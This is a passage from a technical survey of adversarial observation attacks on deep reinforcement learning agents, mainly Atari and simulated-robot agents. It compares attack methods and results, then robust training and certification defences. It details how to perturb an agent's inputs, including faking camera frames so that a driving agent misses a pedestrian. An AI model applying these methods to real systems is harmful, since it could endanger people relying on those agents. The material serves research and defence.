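These attacks target older kinds of agent. DreamerV3 is more recent and learns a world model, a network that summarises what the agent has seen so far and predicts what will happen next. *WMAttack* (2026) searches automatically for the best attack settings against DreamerV3 on Atari games. The next table gives the results for five games. The budgets are presumably in steps of 1/255.

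| Game | L∞ budget | Gradient steps | Actions changed | Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 20 | 20 | 74% | 97% |
| Breakout | 10 | 12 | 48% | 88% |
| Chopper Command | 20 | 4 | 57% | 84% |
| Assault | 8 | 10 | 52% | 52% |
| Freeway | 10 | 18 | 52% | 0% |

DreamerV3 is therefore also vulnerable, but the share of changed actions poorly predicts how much score the agent loses. About half the actions changed in each of Breakout, Assault and Freeway, but the agent lost 88% of its score in Breakout, 52% in Assault and none in Freeway. In Breakout, the agent loses a life when it misses the ball, whereas many wrong moves in Freeway may only delay the chicken it is guiding across a road. The agent may also have lost nothing in Freeway because it scored nothing there even without the perturbations.

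Perturbation budgets are now much larger than in 2017. A budget of 20/255 is 0.078, or 78 times the 0.001 that halved many scores in the first experiments. *CIVA* (2026) attacks DreamerV3 on Pong, a walking robot and the survival game Crafter, and uses 24/255 because a much smaller budget "barely degrades the agent". This suggests that DreamerV3 is harder to disrupt than the early agents, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differ and CIVA allows only a few gradient steps per frame.

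An attacker can also target the agent's world model instead of its action. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) perturbs the image so that the network's internal summary moves towards that of a different state, and the agent plans as if it were in that state. *ARB4WM* (2026) provides a common set of FGSM and PGD attacks for comparing Dreamer-family agents. Both assume full access to the agent's parameters, as Huang and colleagues did in their first tests.

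## What can an attacker gain by planning over a whole episode?

An attacker using FGSM tries to change an agent's next action, but changing one action does not always lower the agent's score. Suppose a robot walks down a corridor in five steps and chooses the left or right lane at each step. The fourth square of the left lane is a hole. The robot scores 10 points if it reaches the end and 0 if it falls, and it has learned to keep right.

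| Steps at which the attacker changes the action | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 |

FGSM attacks each step separately, and its loss does not depend on what happens afterwards. With a small budget, it may even be more likely to change actions that don't affect the score. The robot probably has a strong preference for the right lane at step 4, where mistakes lost a lot of reward in training, and weaker preferences at the other steps. FGSM could then change four of the five actions without lowering the score.

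Now suppose the corridor has three lanes, with the hole in the fourth square of the left lane. The robot starts in the right lane and can move only one lane per step, so the attacker has to cause two wrong moves, the first into the middle lane and the second into the hole. An attacker who considers one step at a time has no reason to cause the first move, because the robot would still avoid the hole if left alone afterward.

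### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced a formal model of this problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule p for how one state leads to the next, a reward R, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The SA-MDP adds a set B(s) for each state s, which contains the observations that the attacker may show the agent there. With an L∞ budget, B(s) contains everything within ε of s. Each step then has three stages:

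1. The attacker sees the true state s and picks an observation ν(s) from B(s).
2. The agent chooses an action using its policy π and the false observation ν(s).
3. The environment moves to the next state from the true state s and gives the reward for what really happened.

In the SA-MDP, the attacker changes what the agent observes but not its actual state. For example, a false satellite-navigation reading may cause a car to steer into a wall, but the reading does not itself move the car. In other models, an opponent pushes the robot or changes the friction of the floor.

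If the agent's policy is fixed, finding the best attack is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's possible actions are the observations in B(s), and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent and its environment together make up the attacker's environment. The lowest value to which the attacker can reduce the agent's future reward satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a)[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

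Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the true V. In the three-lane corridor, the attacker can work backwards. Suppose there is no discount and some allowed observation makes the robot step left from any square. If the robot is in the middle lane before step 4, its value under attack is 0. Its value is also 0 if it is in the right lane before step 3, because the attacker can move it to the middle. By the same reasoning, its value is 0 at the start, although it would be 10 without an attack.

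### Why there may be no best policy under attack

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other policy in every state. The 2020 paper proves that this can fail under attack, using an example with three states, which we can picture as rooms. In each room, the agent can stay or move on to the next, and room 3 leads back to room 1. It earns 1 point for leaving room 1 and 1 point whenever it stays in room 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can make any room look like any other. (The paper's printed list of transitions contains slips, but its values fit these rules.)

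| Policy | Value under attack, room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from room 1, stay in rooms 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random with equal chances | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attack, the first policy is worth 100 in every room, the highest possible value. The attacker reduces this to zero by making room 1 look like room 2, and rooms 2 and 3 look like room 1. The attack doesn't lower the random policy's value, because that policy behaves the same way whatever it observes.

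A policy that was best in every room would have to be worth 100 in room 2. For that, the agent must stay there whichever room the attacker shows it, so it must always stay. But then it also stays in room 1 and earns nothing, while the random policy earns 50 there. No single policy is therefore best in all three rooms, though a designer can still look for the best policy from a given starting room. The proof covers policies that use only the current observation, and an agent that remembers earlier ones may do better.

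### Choosing when to attack

The simplest form of planning is to choose which frames to perturb. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) wanted to perturb few frames, because an attack on every frame is easier to detect. An episode of L steps allows 2ᴸ choices of frames, which is too many to search, so they used a simple rule. For each frame they computed

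c(s) = highest action probability − lowest action probability,

and attacked only if c(s) reached a threshold. For DQN agents, they first turned the Q-values into probabilities with softmax. When they attacked, they used the Carlini–Wagner method to make the agent take its least preferred action.

The rule assumes that when an agent strongly prefers one action, taking a different one could lower its score. In one game of Pong, a perturbation changed "up" to "down" as the ball approached, and the agent lost the point. A perturbation while the ball was far away had no effect on the score. Across five Atari games, the timed attack lowered scores as much as attacking every frame, but perturbed only a quarter as many frames.

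This rule would probably pick out step 4 in the two-lane corridor. It would probably miss the first wrong move in the three-lane corridor, because the safe lanes there are about equally good for the robot.

In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) point out that other attackers use the opposite rule and perturb frames where the Q-values differ little, because this is harder to notice. They replace the fixed threshold with a DQN that learns whether to attack at each step, while FGSM, PGD or Carlini–Wagner computes the perturbation. The attacker's reward rises with the agent's loss of score and with the share of attacks that change an action, and falls with the share of steps attacked. This attacker can learn to cause an early mistake that lowers the agent's score later, but it also earns reward for changing actions that don't affect the score.

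### Aiming for a harmful action

A Q-value estimates the cost of a mistake more directly than the strength of the agent's preference. Pattanaik and colleagues used Q-values to push agents towards the worst of a few actions. If the action is continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, the attacker can instead take repeated gradient steps that change the observation ŝ to lower

Q(s, π(ŝ)).

The true state s stays fixed because only the observation is false. The original version of this attack used the false observation in both places, so the formula measured how good the action would be if that observation were true. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* reports that the corrected version works better.

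Even with perfect Q-values, this attack may not be the strongest, because Q-values measure the expected return if nobody disturbs the agent after the current step. In the three-lane corridor, moving to the middle lane has a Q-value of 10, the same as keeping right, so the attacker sees no benefit in causing this move.

Agents trained with PPO pose another problem, because PPO learns the value of each state, V(s), but not the value of each action. An attacker who minimises V(ŝ) finds an observation that looks like a bad situation, but that observation may not trigger a bad action. For example, a walking robot may steady itself when the observation suggests it is falling.

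The 2020 paper therefore introduced two attacks that do not need the agent's own value estimates. Robust Sarsa learns a new Q-function from the agent's behaviour. It penalises sharp changes in Q when the action changes slightly, so the gradient gives a more reliable direction. Maximal action difference (MAD) uses no value estimate and searches for the observation that changes the agent's action most.

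For continuous actions, MAD is the closest counterpart to FGSM because it also considers only the current decision. But it cannot work in a single step, because the difference between the original and new actions is at its minimum of zero at the true observation, so the gradient there is also zero. MAD moves away from this point by adding random noise to its gradient steps.

### Planning a series of mistakes

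Lin and colleagues also designed an "enchanting" attack, which leads the agent to a state the attacker has chosen. At each step, the attack does the following:

1. Sample 2,000 sequences of future actions and predict where each one leads, using a network trained to predict video frames.
2. Keep the 400 sequences that end closest to the target state, sample new ones like them, and repeat.
3. Perturb the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence.
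4. Plan again from the next frame, in case the perturbation failed.

The attack reached its target more than 70% of the time. But the attacker has to know in advance which state would be harmful.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement by solving the attacker's reinforcement learning problem directly. The attacker is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget. The agent acts on the perturbed observation, and the attacker receives the negative of the agent's reward. PPO updates the attacker's weights. Training the attacker requires no gradients from the agent, but it does require running the agent many times. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network may not find the best possible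 attack.

They also attacked an agent that had no neural network, only a table giving the best move from each square of a small grid. The attacker could shift the agent's reported position by one square. The agent reached its goal when it wasn't attacked, but the attacker made it walk into a trap repeatedly. Planning can therefore do serious damage even without a neural network to exploit. However, one square is a large error on a small grid, so the example does not show that tiny perturbations would be enough.

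### Combining planning with gradients

An attacker of this kind is harder to train when the observation is large. For a robot that observes 11 numbers, the network has to choose 11 changes at each step, compared with 28,224 for an Atari agent.

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) made the problem smaller with PA-AD ("policy adversarial actor director"), an attack split into two parts. The director uses reinforcement learning to find which change in the agent's behaviour would do the most damage over the episode. The actor then uses gradients to find an observation within the budget that pushes the agent as far as possible in that direction. Against a DQN agent, the director only has to choose one of the game's actions, of which there are at most 18.

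Sun and colleagues prove that the best director produces the strongest possible attack if the actor solves its problem exactly. In practice, both the director and the actor are approximate. The actor also needs the agent's parameters, unlike Zhang and colleagues' learned attack.

### Scores on four simulated robots

Both teams attacked PPO agents that control simulated robots. The observations are mainly joint positions and velocities, scaled to comparable units, and ε is the L∞ limit on how far the attacker can change them in those units. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes. It omits the usual form of FGSM, which requires a fixed list of actions.

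| Robot | Inputs | ε | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

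The planned attacks did the most damage on all four robots. HalfCheetah and Ant stopped moving under the Robust Sarsa attack, but the learned attack made them move backwards, which gave them negative scores. PA-AD was strongest on every robot except HalfCheetah, and its lead was largest on Ant, which has the most inputs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack based on the agent's own value estimates. It did less damage than random noise, leaving Walker2d with 3,424 points and HalfCheetah with 5,761. We would expect this if the attack makes the robot's situation look bad without triggering bad actions.

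### How much of the damage comes from planning?

A rough way to divide the damage is to compare the points each robot loses under each weaker attack with the points it loses under the strongest.

| Robot | Random noise | Added by MAD | Added by Robust Sarsa | Added by the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 35% | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Walker2d | 40% | 4% | 42% | 15% |
| HalfCheetah | 21% | 47% | 17% | 15% |
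| Ant | 5% | 42% | 18% | 34% |

Considering later rewards accounts for 32% to 56% of the damage, shown in the last two columns together. Planning a whole series of perturbations, shown in the last column alone, adds 15% to 34%. Using gradients to change each action as much as possible adds 4% to 47% beyond random noise.

These shares are approximate because scores vary a great deal between tests. The 2020 paper reported 2,915 points for Hopper under random noise, compared with 2,101 here, although the unattacked scores were the same. Zhang and colleagues also tried many settings for Robust Sarsa and the learned attack and reported the lowest score for each, which makes these two attacks look stronger relative to the others.

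An attacker doesn't need gradients on these robots either. The learned attack uses none, yet it did more damage than MAD and Robust Sarsa on all four. The opposite is true with images. The next table shows scores from Sun and colleagues' experiments with DQN agents on Atari games. The column for gradients without planning shows the attack of Huang and colleagues.

| Game | ε | No attack | Random noise | Planning without gradients (learned attack) | Gradients without planning | Both (PA-AD) |
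|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | 20 | −10 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 53 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 43,615 | 17,012 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 8,152 | 3,820 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 1,693 | 819 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 202 | 30 | 0 |

The learned attacker, which planned without gradients, did little or no more damage than random noise. It had the same number of training steps as PA-AD and might have improved with more. The attack that used gradients without planning did 56% to 88% as much damage as PA-AD. Planning explains at most the remaining 12% to 44%, because some of that difference may come from PA-AD searching more thoroughly for each perturbation. Giving PA-AD and the gradient attack the same number of gradient steps per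 frame would separate the two effects.

Sun and colleagues also tested the attack that aims for the action with the lowest Q-value. It was weaker than Huang and colleagues' attack in six of the seven games, although it had been stronger on cart-pole and mountain car. The budgets in the table are at most about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness step. With changes that small, it may be harder to make the agent choose its worst action than its second choice.

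### Changing what the image shows

Planning helps an attacker choose which mistakes to cause, but a small budget still limits what the attacker can show the agent. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that some recent defences work mainly because attacks limited by a norm rarely change what an image means. In a driving simulator, for example, PGD with a budget of 15/255 covered the image in visible noise, but it still showed the pedestrians on the crossing.

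The paper's own attack, SHIFT, replaces the norm limit with a requirement that the false frame look realistic. It uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in stages. The attacker trains this model on ordinary frames from the environment, so it learns which frames can follow the recent ones. During the attack, the attacker steers the model towards a frame that makes the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A second network, trained to detect unusual frames, helps keep the result realistic.

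SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates a frame that fits what has really happened, but with an important detail changed, such as a pedestrian missing from the crossing. SHIFT-I generates a frame that fits the false frames the agent has already seen. Over several steps, SHIFT-I can make a car appear to have passed the crossing when it has not. According to the paper, SHIFT lowered rewards by more than 50% in various environments and defeated every known defence.

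This exploits a different weakness from FGSM. The pedestrian is still there, so the right action is still to brake, but a human driver who saw only the false frame would also drive on. A policy that depends on the camera alone can hardly be expected to brake, so a defender would need to detect the tampering or use another sensor. The attacker also needs a lot of access, including the true state in real time, the agent's policy and control over what the agent sees.

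### Agents that remember what they saw

If an agent has a world model, one false frame can stay in its internal summary and affect its decisions after the attack has stopped. *ARB4WM* (2026) tests this with four Dreamer-family agents on 20 tasks, half of them robotic manipulation and half other continuous control. Its attacks use five losses:

- **Policy divergence** changes the probabilities of the agent's actions.
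- **Policy entropy** changes how uncertain the agent is about what to do.
- **Value suppression** lowers the agent's estimate of future reward.
- **Latent drift** moves the internal summary away from its normal value.
- **Dynamics consistency** disrupts the match between the summary and what the world model predicted.

For each loss, the benchmark perturbs every frame, half the episode or only occasional frames. Attacks on the value estimate, the internal summary or the world model's predictions could do as much damage as attacks on the action. Early or frequent perturbations were especially harmful.

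The value attack's success seems to conflict with the results for PPO robots, where lowering the value estimate did less damage than noise in two of four cases. Dreamer agents compute the value estimate and the action from the same internal summary, so a perturbation that lowers the value estimate may easily disrupt the action too. Early perturbations may do harm by creating false memories, but an early mistake also leaves more time to lose reward. Resetting the agent's memory when the attack stops would help separate these two explanations.

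The attacker in ARB4WM maximises its chosen loss separately for each frame and does not learn from the outcome of the episode. An attacker that plans, as PA-AD does, might therefore do more damage than the benchmark measures.

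## Can policies be trained or certified to withstand perturbed observations?

Adversarial training is harder for a policy than for an image classifier because a policy's training data depend on its own actions. If an attacker alters what the agent observes during training, the agent acts differently, reaches different states and collects different rewards.

Training under a strong attack can also fail because an agent that always gets the lowest score cannot tell which of its moves were better. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, PGD with a budget of 1/255 reduced an ordinary DQN agent's score in Pong from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. An agent trained with half of its frames perturbed by this attack scored only 10.1 without an attack and still −21 with one.

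PPO agents did even worse. On Hopper, an agent attacked in half of its training steps scored 174 without an attack, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary agent, and one attacked in every step scored 6. A missing reward signal may not be the whole explanation, because this training used the weak attack that only makes the agent's situation look bad. That attack lowered a trained Walker2d agent's score by less than 1%, yet Walker2d agents trained on it scored below zero. The attack depends on the agent's value estimates, which change throughout training, and this may have made learning unstable.

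### Penalising changes of action

The SA-MDP paper proposes a defence that leaves the training episodes alone. The agent acts on true observations, and a penalty in the loss measures how much an attacker could have changed each action. The penalty is based on a theorem about any fixed policy:

largest loss of value ≤ K × largest change in the action probabilities,

where K = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest reward.

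The theorem gives a reason to keep actions steady, but its limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent's total discounted reward is at most 100, while K is about 19,800. The limit is therefore informative only if no attack can shift the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point.

For a DQN agent, the penalty (SA-DQN) is

the sum over states s of max{ max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c },

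where a\* is the agent's preferred action in the true state, and the inner maximum is over every allowed observation ŝ and every other action a. Suppose a Pong agent prefers "up", but some allowed frame gives "up" a value of 1.7 and "stay" a value of 1.9. The penalty is then 0.2. Training lowers it until "up" leads by at least c in every allowed frame, after which the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects the weights.

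PPO agents for robots output an average action μ(s) and add random variation to it. Their penalty (SA-PPO) is

½ × the sum over s of max over ŝ of Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))²/σᵢ²,

where σᵢ² is the variance of the i-th part of the action, such as the force on one joint. The MAD attack maximises this same quantity, so an SA-PPO agent has in effect trained against MAD.

On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 inputs, SA-PPO scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks. Ordinary PPO's score fell from 5,271 to 884. In Pong, SA-DQN scored 21 with and without a PGD attack.

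### Training on guaranteed ranges

SA-DQN treats every change of action alike, although some changes barely reduce the agent's reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces RADIAL, which weighs each possible change by how much reward the agent would lose.

RADIAL first computes a range for each network output that contains its value under every perturbation within the budget. It does this by passing lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, its output must lie between 0.7 and 1.3. The ranges are always valid, but they grow wider than necessary over many layers.

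For a DQN agent that took action a, the additional loss is the sum over the other actions y of

D × max(0, highest possible Q(y) − lowest possible Q(a) + D/2),

where D is the amount by which Q(a) exceeds Q(y) in the true state, or zero if it does not. Suppose the Pong agent's values are 2.0 for "up", 1.8 for "stay" and −1.0 for "down", and an attacker might move each of them by up to 1.2.

| Other action | D | Highest possible value | Lowest possible value of "up" | Loss |
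|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46 |
| Down | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 × 0.9 = 2.70 |

"Down" contributes most of the loss, even though its range does not overlap with that of "up", because choosing it would be a serious mistake and the formula sets a wide margin. SA-DQN's loss would depend on "stay" instead, since that action is closest to overtaking "up".

This formula does not work for continuous actions. For PPO, RADIAL uses the ranges to compute an upper limit on the training loss under attack. The calculation assigns the lowest probability an attacker could cause to actions that turned out well, and the highest to actions that turned out badly.

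### Training against a learned attacker

Neither method takes account of how an attacker plans over a whole episode. Alternating training does, by training the agent together with a learned attacker. The attacker learns to lower the fixed agent's return, then the agent learns to raise its return against the fixed attacker, and the two steps repeat. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed this in 2021 alongside their learned attack. The goal is

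maximise over policies π the minimum over attackers ν of the return.

In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Li, Lv and colleagues studied this max–min goal under the name ARPO. They also tested their own variant, BARPO, which mixes in ordinary training and uses an attacker that tries to change the action as much as possible instead of minimising the return.

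The comparison includes WocaR, which estimates the agent's return under the worst attack and adds a smoothness penalty. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the lowest score across six attacks: random noise, the value-based attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa, a learned attacker and PA-AD. The attack budgets are 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two robots.

| Method | What it used in training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
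|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | no attack | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| SA-PPO | largest change of action, as a penalty | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | guaranteed ranges | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | estimated worst return | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
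| ARPO | attacker that minimises return | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| BARPO | attacker that changes the action most | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Every defence raised the lowest score on every robot, but most agents still lost much of their clean score under the strongest attack. ARPO lost only 4% on Ant, but 52% on Hopper. BARPO, which had the highest score under attack on all four robots, lost between 34% and 64% of its clean score.

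Measured robustness depends heavily on the test attack. SA-PPO kept 79% to 99% of its clean score against MAD, which targets what SA-PPO's penalty controls, but only 20% to 44% against the strongest attack on each robot. That attack was PA-AD on three robots and the learned attacker on HalfCheetah, both of which came after SA-PPO.

Newer attacks may also have changed the ranking of the defences. Oikarinen and colleagues reported that RADIAL consistently outperformed earlier methods, including SA-PPO, but in Li and colleagues' tests it did worse than SA-PPO on three robots and about equally well on Ant. Differences between training runs could also explain this. Li and colleagues reduced the influence of luck by training each method 17 times and reporting the median, but they were comparing their own method with competing ones.

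### Does robustness cost performance?

Alternating training made agents perform much worse without an attack. ARPO's clean scores were 32% lower than PPO's on Hopper and 72% lower on HalfCheetah. Its small loss under attack on Ant is less impressive than it looks, because its clean score there was less than a third of PPO's.

The SA-MDP paper uses an example with three rooms to show that an attacker can force a designer to give up value in one state to protect another. In its experiments, however, the smoothness penalty sometimes raised scores on unperturbed observations, as on Humanoid.

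Li and colleagues argue that the goals need not conflict if the attacker is limited to false observations that would not change the best action. Under this restriction, some policy is best both without an attack and under the strongest attack. In the three rooms, for example, the attacker could no longer make a room where the agent should stay look like one it should leave.

Their argument depends on how often the restriction holds. They consider it reasonable for most practical tasks, and it seems plausible for Pong, where a faint change to the screen rarely alters the right move. It is harder to justify for robots, because a slightly different joint angle usually requires a slightly different force. The attacks in the table could use any observation within the budget.

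Li and colleagues argue that ARPO fails to find policies that are both optimal and robust, even if such policies exist, because its search gets stuck. The strongest attacker drastically lowers the return of fragile policies, so training can't pass through them by gradual improvement and stops at a robust but poor policy. In a small example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck this way.

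The experiments support part of this account. Adding ordinary training to ARPO raised its clean score from 2,101 to 3,699 on Hopper and from 1,412 to 4,997 on HalfCheetah, so most of the performance lost by training against a strong attacker was avoidable. BARPO's clean scores were no better than those of ARPO with ordinary training on three of the four robots, but its lowest score under attack was higher on all four. On Ant, it was 2,825 compared with 1,185.

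Robust training can therefore avoid a large loss of clean performance at these budgets. It is less clear whether it avoids a small one, because SA-PPO and BARPO beat ordinary PPO on Hopper and Walker2d but scored slightly lower on HalfCheetah and Ant.

### Attacks that leave something to learn

BARPO weakens the attacker by changing its goal. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much reward the attacker can make unattainable.

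They use the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a badly distorted observation on open ground, but on the bridge the same distortion may make a fall unavoidable, however long the agent trains. The agent should learn to take another route if there is one. Otherwise, attacks on the bridge must stay weak enough for the agent to cross, so the same attack budget doesn't suit both the bridge and open ground.

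A reward-preserving attack must satisfy

best value under this attack ≥ W + α(C − W),

where C is the best value without an attack, W is the best value under the worst attack, and α is between 0 and 1. "Best" refers to an agent that has adapted to the attack. If an action is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, α = 0.6 requires the attack to leave at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 within reach.

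The setting α also determines how cautious the agent is. It switches to a safer route roughly when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in the ordinary case. With α = 0.6, a detour that loses 10 points in the ordinary case has to gain at least 15 in the worst case. With α = 0.3, it has to gain just over 4.

Nobody can compute these best values for a large task, so Schott and colleagues approximate them. At each step, the training program does the following:

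1. Use a gradient attack to choose the direction of the perturbation.
2. Estimate the return for 40 possible sizes, using a network trained for this purpose and a slightly older copy of the agent.
3. Find the largest size that keeps the required share of the return.
4. Draw the actual size at random, mostly below this limit but occasionally above it.

The experiments on HalfCheetah started from an agent already trained with soft actor-critic. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed size resisted that size well, but did not resist much smaller or larger attacks as well. Drawing the size at random from the whole range during training gave broader protection. Reward-preserving training with α = 0.6 gave higher returns under attack than either approach, and higher returns than random-size training when there was no attack.

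These results come from one robot and three training runs per setting. The main tests used the same gradient attack as training, so they do not show whether the agent would withstand an attacker that plans, such as PA-AD.

### What a certificate guarantees

All these scores are only upper limits, like robust accuracy measured with an attack. A certificate gives a lower limit that holds for every attack within the budget.

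The simplest kind of certificate guarantees that the agent's action at one step will not change. The ranges used in training can prove this if the preferred action's lowest possible value exceeds every other action's highest. The SA-MDP paper reports how many actions could be certified for SA-DQN agents trained with such ranges, at a budget of 1/255.

| Game | Score without attack | Score under PGD | Actions certified |
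|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

In the tested Pong games, the attacker could not change any action, so the scores were guaranteed too. The few uncertified actions in BankHeist are enough to rule out such a guarantee, because one changed action can take the agent to states that the test never visited and the certificates do not cover.

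An agent without a certificate may still be robust. A Pong agent trained using SA-DQN with PGD instead of ranges still scored 21 under attack, although none of its actions could be certified.

Oikarinen and colleagues use the ranges to estimate the worst return of a whole episode. At each step, their program lists the actions an attacker might be able to cause and takes the one the agent rates lowest. This is fast, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be the worst return. In the three-lane corridor, it takes two wrong moves to reach the hole. The agent gives the middle lane the same value as the right lane, so the program does not necessarily choose the first wrong move.

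Guarantees about return usually require the agent to add random noise to its own observations. If the noise is much larger than the perturbation, the agent receives nearly the same range of inputs with or without an attack. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes a 2021 result by Kumar and colleagues that makes this approach usable for whole episodes. Even if the attacker adapts during the episode, a bound only has to cover an attacker who uses the entire perturbation budget on the first step.

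Suppose the return always lies between 0 and 100, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the perturbations of the whole episode have a combined L2 length of at most ε. The average return can then fall by no more than

100 × [2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 4 points if ε is a tenth of σ, but 38 points if they are equal. More noise gives a stronger guarantee but makes it harder for the agent to do its task.

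The budget here covers the whole episode, whereas the robot attacks could use their full budget at every step. Spread evenly over 1,000 steps, an L2 budget of ε allows a change of only about 0.03ε per step.

An average can also hide disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang therefore certify a measure that penalises variation in the return X:

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)], with β < 0.

For small β, this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. Suppose one policy always earns 50, while another earns 0 or 100 with equal probability. Both average 50, but with β = −0.1 the second policy is worth only 6.9.

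The method finds a lower bound by replacing the possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to search, containing every distribution within a certain statistical distance of the unattacked one. The lowest value in this set cannot be higher than the value under any real attack, though it may be much lower. The method covers L1, L2 and similar budgets, but not L∞.

Their experiments on standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem suggest that training can improve the certificates. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained for average return, especially at larger budgets. This was true even when the certificate concerned the average return. Too much risk aversion made the agents overcautious and lowered the bounds.

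### Ordinary changes to the image

Certificates and robust training protect against perturbations of a stated size. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested changes that require no knowledge of the policy: rotating, shifting or blurring the screen, changing its brightness and contrast, altering its perspective, and adding compression artefacts.

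These changes did as much damage to ordinary Atari agents as the Carlini–Wagner attack, and sometimes more. On a scale from 0 (no damage) to 1 (the worst possible score), shifting the JamesBond screen by one pixel caused damage of 0.87, compared with 0.45 for Carlini–Wagner. Rotating the BankHeist screen by 1.4 degrees caused damage of 0.997.

Korkmaz also reports that agents trained for certified robustness were more vulnerable than ordinary agents to several of these changes. This is consistent with the certificates, which cover changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, because moving a bright ball by one pixel changes some pixels by almost their full range. But training for robustness within a small L∞ budget may reduce robustness to other changes. Similarly, boosted trees hardened against large changes to a few pixels became easier to fool with small changes to many.

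Some of the test changes were severe. In Riverraid, the brightness and contrast setting multiplied each pixel by 2.4 and subtracted 275. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this turns every pixel value below about 115 black and could erase parts of the game. Korkmaz measured similarity with a neural network that imitates human perception, and by that measure this change was smaller than the Carlini–Wagner perturbation. The small shifts and rotations are more convincing because they leave every object on the screen recognisable.

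Policies could be trained for these changes as well. Oikarinen and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that RADIAL's ranges could cover rotations and changes of colour or brightness. The designer would still have to specify each kind of change in advance. The 2025 comparison of defences does not show whether newer methods share the weakness, because its robots receive measurements instead of images.
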